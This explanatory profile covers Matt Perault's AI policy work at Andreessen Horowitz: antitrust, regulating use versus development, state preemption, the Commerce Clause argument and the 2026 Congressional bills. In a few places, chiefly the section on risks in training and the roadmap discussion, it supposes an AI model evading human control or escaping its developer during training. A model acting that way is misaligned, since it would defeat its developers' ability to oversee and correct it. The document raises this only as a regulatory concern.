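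He warned that blocking such deals would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already raised their money, from newcomers that could no longer do so. He also argued that venture capital firms would invest less in startups that large companies could not fund or buy. His new employer would have had good reason to agree, but he had defended Facebook's acquisitions with much the same argument in 2019.

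The regulators feared a repeat of search and social media, where they had acted late. Dogan, writing in the same ProMarket symposium, described them as sceptical of the companies' assurances but noted that they had brought no formal challenge. Another ProMarket article argued that a cloud company that combines financing with exclusive rights can shut out smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, which may be just as good but cannot afford to invest billions in a customer. Kazimirov warned of "quasi-mergers", arrangements that let a large company absorb a rival without a merger review. He wanted agencies to look now at signs such as unusually high prices and discontinued products, rather than try to restore competition ten years later. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that Britain had let Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic pass on technical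 grounds.

Perault's evidence was mostly about chatbots, where competition was plain to see. An active chatbot market does not answer the objection about CoreWeave, which concerns cloud computing. Perault partly accepted that objection, though, because he wanted agencies to keep examining exclusivity terms and access to chips and cloud services. He also thought they should study whether hiring away a startup's founders, as Microsoft, Amazon and Google had done, hurts consumers in the long run. He differed from the critics mainly over timing, since he wanted "learning, not litigation". Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, has since made a similar complaint that regulators moved before anyone could identify significant harm. Kazimirov's side can reply by pointing to the FTC's defeat by Meta, in which the agency may have sued too late.

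Perault saw lawmakers as the greater danger. He listed proposals for risk assessments, safety disclosures and licences, and a Colorado law requiring developers of "high risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect consumers. A large company can assign thousands of lawyers and teams of engineers to such duties, while a startup has to take people off its product. He cited David Dayen, an anti-monopoly journalist, who argued that existing consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust laws already cover harmful uses of AI. Perault had made the same argument about political ads in 2023 and here extended it to AI in general.

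Perault acknowledged that safer products might be worth some loss of competition. He answered that nobody knew how the laws' benefits compared with their drawbacks, so legislators should be cautious. But the same uncertainty applies to his claim that the laws threatened competition more than the investments did, and he measured neither effect. His description of AI markets as "intensely competitive" also fits poorly with his 2023 prediction that startups would stay away without Section 230 immunity, which Congress had still not granted.

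### Other articles and his work for Lawfare at a16z

Perault supported some new rules. Before the 2022 midterm elections, he wrote an article for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute titled *Congress Must Act To Establish Sensible Rules on Electoral Speech*. In another Knight Institute piece, he asked whether a formal process could solve the problem of jawboning, the practice of officials informally pressing platforms to change what they publish. In an article listed by ProMarket, he argued that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen's 2021 leak of internal documents would hurt decision-making at technology companies and probably lead Facebook to narrow its research.

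Since he joined a16z, Perault's main appearance in Lawfare seems to have been as a guest on its podcast, not as a writer. In *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025), he explained the policy programme that a16z promotes for "Little Tech", its name for startups and small technology companies. His host, Kevin Frazier, is also a contributing editor. Two weeks earlier, Perault discussed regulation and startups on another podcast, the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025).

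Lawfare gives his a16z title in the episode's introduction, on his contributor page and in the note under his articles, but the note does not mention that the firm invests in AI startups. The note now also appears under the 2023 article, so readers could think he wrote it as an a16z employee. He wrote that article while directing the UNC centre, whose founding donors included Google and Microsoft, two of the companies he expected to lose Section 230 protection. His fuller disclosure in ProMarket stated that private companies helped to fund his centre and that he had consulting clients in the technology industry, but it did not name them.

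## Heading AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz

The Information, a technology news site, reported in mid-November 2024 that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had hired Perault as head of AI policy in its Washington office. ChainCatcher's *a16z appoints former Facebook policy director Matt Perault* (2024), which relayed the story, said he would lead the firm's bipartisan work on AI startups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In October 2026 he still held the post. He oversees the firm's AI policy strategy and helps the startups it has invested in deal with AI policy, according to his biography on a16z's website.

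Perault works alongside two more senior colleagues, Collin McCune and Jai Ramaswamy. According to a16z's *Policy & Regulation*, McCune, the head of government affairs, oversees political and policy strategy, while Ramaswamy, the chief legal and policy officer, oversees legal, compliance and government affairs work. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, McCune called Perault the lead on AI policy and mentioned the firm's "huge crypto effort" as well.

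The firm exerts much of its influence through McCune. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call a16z before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans, and that McCune is their sounding board. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* (April 2026), Perault told McCune that he looks for policies the firm could support, while McCune understands how a bill becomes law.

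The firm's position also predates his job. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policies the "#1 threat" to startups. That year the firm also fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The firm's main principle is that the law should regulate the use of AI, not its development. Perault said McCune, Ramaswamy and the two founders had established it "before I arrived at the firm". He had also argued for it himself before he joined, about political ads in 2023 and about AI in general in ProMarket in 2024.

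### Regulating use, not development

Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice from an online video and uses it to phone her father and ask for $5,000 to pay a lawyer. Under a rule on AI use, the caller has committed fraud, just as he would have if he had imitated her without software. Prosecutors can charge him, and the father can sue him. The startup that made the voice-cloning tool does not have to file anything in advance, but it may be liable under existing law if it was negligent or knowingly helped.

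A rule on development would give the startup duties before anyone made a call. The startup might have to assess the risk of impersonation, test its safeguards, hire an auditor and publish the results. A regulator could fine it for skipping a step even if nobody ever misused the tool.

The rule on use does little for the father if the caller is abroad and the police cannot find him. The rule on development does little if the fraudster uses a model from a developer beyond the law's reach, or if the startup completes its paperwork and releases a dangerous tool anyway. Perault stresses the last possibility. On the podcast, he asked whether an impact assessment would prevent fraud and answered, "Maybe in some circumstances, but I think the chances are pretty small." His doubt is fair for a written assessment, but less convincing for a duty to build in a particular safeguard, such as proof that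 the speaker has consented to having her voice copied.

His other argument is that startups cannot absorb legal costs that large companies can. He had made this claim since 2023 without data. In September 2025 he and Ramaswamy cited a study of Europe's privacy law that found profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones. The study supports the general point, but Europe's law applies to companies of every size, whereas a law on AI development can exempt small ones.

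### What the roadmap would require

Andreessen Horowitz published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a nine-part programme for Congress, some time after California enacted a transparency law for advanced AI in September 2025. The first part would confirm that existing criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust laws apply when someone uses AI. Several others concern public spending on research, training and computing power.

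It also contains some duties for companies. Developers of base models, the general models on which others build products, would have to disclose:

- who built the model, when they released it and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, its languages and the kinds of input and output it supports;
- its terms of service or licence.

Companies that provide AI services would have to protect minors:

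- they would exclude children under 13 unless a parent consented;
- for users they know to be 13 to 17, they would let parents set privacy and content controls and limit hours of use;
- they would tell those users that the service is an AI, not a person or a licensed professional, and is not meant for emergencies;
- they would adopt procedures for users who mention suicide or self-harm, including referral to prevention services.

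The disclosure rules regulate development, so they are an exception to the firm's principle. But they would add little burden, because less powerful models would be exempt, nobody would have to reveal trade secrets, and most large developers already publish these facts. The roadmap would not require developers to test their models for danger, report accidents or admit outside auditors. It suggests that a federal office test models for abilities such as helping with a biological attack or evading human control, but it would not require companies to hand over a model or delay its release.

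In April 2026, Perault defended the firm's approach to children. He opposed bills that would bar everyone under 18 from AI tools, arguing that children will need to know how to use them at work. He supported criminal penalties for people who use AI to solicit minors. He also wanted the government to retrain workers who lose jobs to AI and support them while they are unemployed.

### Congress and the states

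Perault's first long statement for a16z, *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025), appeared days after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American policymakers with a competitive model. He wrote that Texas and California had not set American policy in the space race and should not set AI policy now. He wanted Congress to make any rules on the "design, construction, and performance of AI models" and states to enforce their own laws on crime, consumer protection, civil rights and competition. This would require federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

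He also mentioned a temporary moratorium on state regulation, during which researchers could study the costs and benefits of both AI and AI laws. It resembled the two-year immunity he had proposed for chatbot companies in 2023. Congress soon considered a much longer moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, or five in a later version. Farlow recounts in *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"* that the Senate removed it from a budget bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

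Perault said in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* that the firm had supported the moratorium, but that he understood why state lawmakers thought it undermined their duty to the people who elected them. In April 2026 he described his own position as narrower than the moratorium. The moratorium would have spared only laws that apply to everyone, such as a general fraud statute, but he would also let a state pass a fraud statute aimed at AI.

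After the Senate vote, Perault turned to an argument that did not depend on Congress. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that the Constitution already forbids some state AI laws. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and under the doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even when Congress has passed nothing. Under the Pike balancing test, named after a 1970 Supreme Court case, a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

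A 2023 ruling, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, made such challenges harder to win. The Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were outside California. They could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and they could pass some of the cost on to customers.

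Perault and Ramaswamy replied that small AI developers have none of these options. A developer cannot keep others from using an open-source model in New York once it is published, limit a report on its safety practices to one state, or recover the cost from customers who pay nothing. The two acknowledged that a judge might treat free access as merely a company's preferred way of doing business, which the Constitution does not protect.

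Their main example was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed. It required certain developers to adopt a safety protocol, describe their tests and prevent "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The argument about open-source models is strong, because their developers cannot leave the New York market. Their account of the act's benefits is much weaker. They wrote that the act lacked "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use", but they also warned that it could stop a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would be a protection. They also did not give the training cost at which the act would apply or name a startup that would reach it.

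One lawsuit over a state AI law has since gone in the firm's favour. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, one of the laws Perault and Ramaswamy had criticised, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement. Because the state gave way so early, the case is poor evidence of how judges would rule on such a law after a full argument.

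That same month, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, complained that judges almost never have the data to compare a law's costs with its benefits. On the podcast, Perault said that better data might lead courts to strike down some laws and uphold others, and he was puzzled that anyone objected. At UNC, he had also repeatedly called for more evidence before lawmakers acted. In court, though, the side that wants a law struck down would usually have the better figures, since a company can count its compliance costs more easily than a state can count the accidents its law prevented.

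The usual reply is that states have acted because Congress has not. Fortune's August commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argued that the feared patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because laws in California, New York and Illinois increasingly work as national standards. If those laws converge, startups have less to track. But Perault objects to one state setting rules for the whole country. He has said that Democrats who are happy to let California and New York do it would be more anxious if Texas and Florida tried.

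He also answers that congressional inaction "doesn't really change the remit of a state". He is right as a matter of constitutional law, but that doesn't settle what should happen until Congress acts. If states stand back and Congress passes nothing, nobody regulates AI development, and that is acceptable only if such regulation would do little good.

### Risks that arise in training

Some dangers arise before a model has any users. For example, a model could escape its developer's control during training or internal testing. Rules on use do little about this danger, because there is no customer misuse for a court to punish.

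Perault came closest to answering this objection in a16z's April podcast, where he suggested that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, could offer a range of affordable safety tests. Companies would test their models, and customers and government buyers would compare the results. He opposed making any score a condition of release because that would amount to a licence, and he expected a few large companies to shape the test in their favour over time.

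He also objected to voluntary schemes that gave companies protection from lawsuits for earning a safety certificate. Startups that found the certificate harder to get would be at a disadvantage, even though applying was optional. In 2023 he had wanted temporary legal protection for chatbot companies, but not as a reward for passing a test.

These are serious points about competition, but they don't address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control during training. Published scores help people choose between products, so they don't help with a model that is still in the laboratory. His constitutional argument doesn't apply to a federal testing law, because he accepts that Congress may regulate development. That leaves only his arguments about cost and capture by large companies, and the cost argument is much weaker if the law exempts small developers.

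The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, tried to do that. Its requirements increased with the developer's size, and one sponsor said it covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Perault could reply that such limits can change. Within months of introducing the RAISE Act, New York's legislators amended it to cover distillation, a technique in which developers use one model to train another, often at much lower cost.

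### The firm's interests

Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that would have to comply with these laws. Martin Casado, a partner who led its campaign against SB 1047, told Fortune (2024), "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" He said he should have a voice in the debate but not drive it, and conceded that he had been driving it.

The watchdog group The Midas Project has made the most detailed complaint. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026) surveyed 18 of the firm's investments, including a network of fake accounts that posts AI-generated ads, companion apps he linked to suicide, and a platform hosting thousands of deepfake models, most depicting identifiable women. He argued that many of these companies broke rules or exploited gaps in them while the firm spent tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy.

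In its roadmap, a16z answers that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money on products that turned out to be unsafe or misleading. That gives the firm a reason to care whether its companies survive, but less reason to care about harm to non-customers, such as a woman in a deepfake. Many of Johnston's examples are harmful uses that Perault says the law should punish, so they don't refute his principle, but they do raise the question of whether the firm would welcome strict enforcement against its own companies.

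Mike Masnick raised a different objection in Techdirt in June 2026, writing that the firm's concern for Little Tech "always rang hollow" because co-founder Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. Investing in startups can conflict with serving on a large company's board, but Perault's proposals could help Meta as well as startups, since they would exempt large and small developers from the same state laws.

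The firm's money and contacts give these arguments more reach than they would have had from a university. The Revolving Door Project, another critical watchdog, lists several former a16z staff in the Trump administration, including Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. In 2025 the firm joined investor Ron Conway and OpenAI president Greg Brockman in putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Perault works on policy, while McCune is responsible for the firm's political strategy.

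The super PAC has done badly. It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, and he lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In October the group reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted his gift, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Hashim and Irwin attributed the group's troubles to its support for positions, above all preemption without an equivalent federal standard, that voters no longer accepted after a series of incidents with AI systems.

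### Congress in December 2026

Perault had noticed the change in April, when he said of preemption that "the general perception has moved against us". But the White House had just proposed that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states the power to police harmful conduct. Perault called the proposal a valuable starting point, and McCune thought a law might pass by the end of the year.

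In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft offered Perault's side preemption, but only with federal rules on the most advanced models. Critics on the other side objected to the preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for such models, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

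The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan had co-sponsored with Obernolte, was meant to set uniform national standards. But her November revision sets a federal floor instead, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under a floor, a startup must meet the federal rules and any stricter state rules, rather than the single set of rules it would have under a federal ceiling.

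By 4 December there were three main bills on advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the kind of licence Perault had warned against. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say it would formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, addressing risks that a rule on use misses.

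Congress has passed none of them. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes the preemption Perault wants even less likely. If Congress deadlocks, a16z's companies would avoid the new federal rules, but the state laws he has spent two years opposing would remain in force.
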